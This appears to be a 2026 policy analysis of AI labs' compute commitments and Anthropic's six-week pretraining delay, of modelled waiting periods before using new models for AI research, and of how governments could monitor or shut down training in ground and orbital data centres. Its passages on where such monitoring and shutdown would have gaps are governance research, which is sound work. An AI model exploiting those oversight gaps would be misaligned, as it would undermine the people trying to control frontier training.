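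Some evidence also suggests that revenue depends on new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to help build their successors.

However, a lab that postpones a training run can still earn money from its chips by using them to serve customers on its existing models. In a shortage it can do so immediately, but the amount it could sell is limited. Serving paying customers accounted for only about 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so the company would need nearly four times as much paid use to fill all its chips that way. Existing models also become harder to sell as competitors release better ones.

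The commitments therefore discourage delaying training less than they discourage withholding a finished model. A lab that delays training keeps its current sales and frees some chips for other work, while a lab that withholds a finished model has already paid for it and gives up the income.

Labs would feel pressure to keep going even without these bills. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise blamed commercial incentives for the danger of a race to the bottom. Labs can't easily solve this themselves, because competition law may prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

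As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. This helps its board resist shareholders who want faster growth, but it does not reduce what the company owes Amazon.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a model. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also took the more expensive step of pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

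A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the registration statement that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The delay shows that this conclusion was too strong, though Mowshowitz had also suspected the company of understating to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety.

The delay probably wasted little compute. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. Even if every chip set aside for the run stood idle, the loss would be about $160 million at about $2.30 per chip-hour. Anthropic's commitments come to about $8.2 billion over six weeks. The next model may need a much larger run, but even ten times as much compute would cost only a fifth of that.

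Lost sales could matter more. Anthropic needs revenue to grow about 25% a quarter to meet its 2027 commitments without spending a larger share of revenue on them. If all that growth depended on the new model and slipped by six weeks, revenue would be about 10% lower than planned at any later date, a shortfall of $12 billion against the $122 billion it needs that year. That is an upper limit, because existing models would bring in some of the growth. Anthropic could cover the shortfall from its cash. Investors did not seem worried either. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news.

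The delay is good evidence that a lab with $900 billion of commitments can still postpone a training run. But it was a fairly easy test, because Anthropic had just raised a record sum on the stock market and its heaviest payments are still to come. A better test would be a long delay in 2028 or 2029, when commitments average $117 billion a year, or one during a slump.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is probably this small because competitors keep working and Anthropic's researchers can continue with the models they have. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. They can both be right, since a delay can shrink a company's lead while barely changing when the industry reaches a given point.

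A repeated wait would do more. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such a rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants in law delayed it by 126 days. The waits add up because they apply to every new model, but research continues during each wait with a model that is only slightly worse.

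Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and probably an international agreement. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which favours pausing AI research as soon as possible. Commitments would matter greatly in a pause of that length. If competitors kept going and immediately took half of Anthropic's customers, Anthropic would run out of cash around the spring of 2029, about a year sooner than if its revenue merely stopped growing.

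Giving up rented chips would not necessarily slow the industry, because SpaceX could rent them to another lab or train its own models on them. A lab that wanted to slow everyone down might do more good by keeping the chips for safety research, although it would still have to pay for them.

### Watching a data centre from outside

Frontier labs' need for so many chips would make it easier for a government to limit training. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about a month on 100,000 H100s but eight years on 1,000. Anyone training a frontier model therefore needs a large site, or several with fast links between them, and such sites have power lines, cooling equipment and building permits that outsiders can see. Epoch AI has used such evidence to track Stargate and Huawei's Horinger campus without access to either.

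Satellite images show how much computing a site could do, but not what it is doing. To tell training from inference, inspectors would need the operator's records, such as how the chips exchange data and for how long. Rented capacity helps because the provider has its own records and can cut off a customer that breaks a rule. However, the provider's account is less trustworthy if it competes with the customer.

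Better algorithms will make this kind of monitoring harder. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, which 1,000 H100s could perform in under three months. A rule based on large buildings would still catch the leading labs but miss smaller ones two years behind.

If a company refused to stop, a government could send inspectors, get a court order or have the electricity cut off. A site with its own gas turbines could keep running longer, but it would still need fuel.

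### Who controls a data centre in orbit

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and no country has sovereignty over the space above its territory. The treaty also makes each state responsible for authorising and supervising what its companies do in space. If the United States registers the Starmind satellites, it would therefore have authority over them wherever they are, and China would have authority over its own.

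A country can regulate any data centre on its soil, including foreign-owned ones. A government that hosted an American lab's servers would lose that power if the lab moved them to orbit. It could still regulate ground stations on its territory and the sale of the lab's services to its citizens.

The United States clearly has authority over Starmind in principle, but that authority has gaps in practice. The FCC treated pollution as outside its powers and would probably treat AI training the same way, so Congress might have to assign an agency to supervise what the chips are used for.

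Inspection would be easy before launch and very hard afterwards. Every satellite has to pass through a factory and a launch site, where inspectors could count its chips and install tamper-resistant monitoring equipment. After launch, nobody could secretly add chips or move them to another building. But inspectors couldn't visit the satellite, and other countries have no right to examine it, because the treaty's provision for visits covers only bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies.

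Outsiders with a suitable telescope might be able to tell a busy satellite from an idle one by the infrared light from its radiator. Like images of buildings on the ground, this light would not show whether the chips were being used to train a model or answer questions.

Switching the satellites off would depend mainly on SpaceX, which will control them from the ground. The American government could order the company to shut them down, and could seize its control centres if it refused. Cutting their communication links would stop users from getting results, but it wouldn't stop the chips, because the satellites make their own power. Destroying the satellites would scatter debris through some of the most useful orbits. Another country that wanted them off would have to persuade Washington or interfere with them itself, and interference could start a serious conflict.

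For now, these difficulties matter more for inference than for training. If AI1's chips were as fast as GB300s, one satellite would match about 180 H100s and would need 44 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. A thousand satellites could do it in 16 days if they worked together perfectly, but the planned laser links are far too slow for that. A government that can monitor large sites on the ground will still be able to see most frontier training. A gap in monitoring would open if a company linked satellites as closely as Google proposes, so inspections should be agreed on before those satellites launch.
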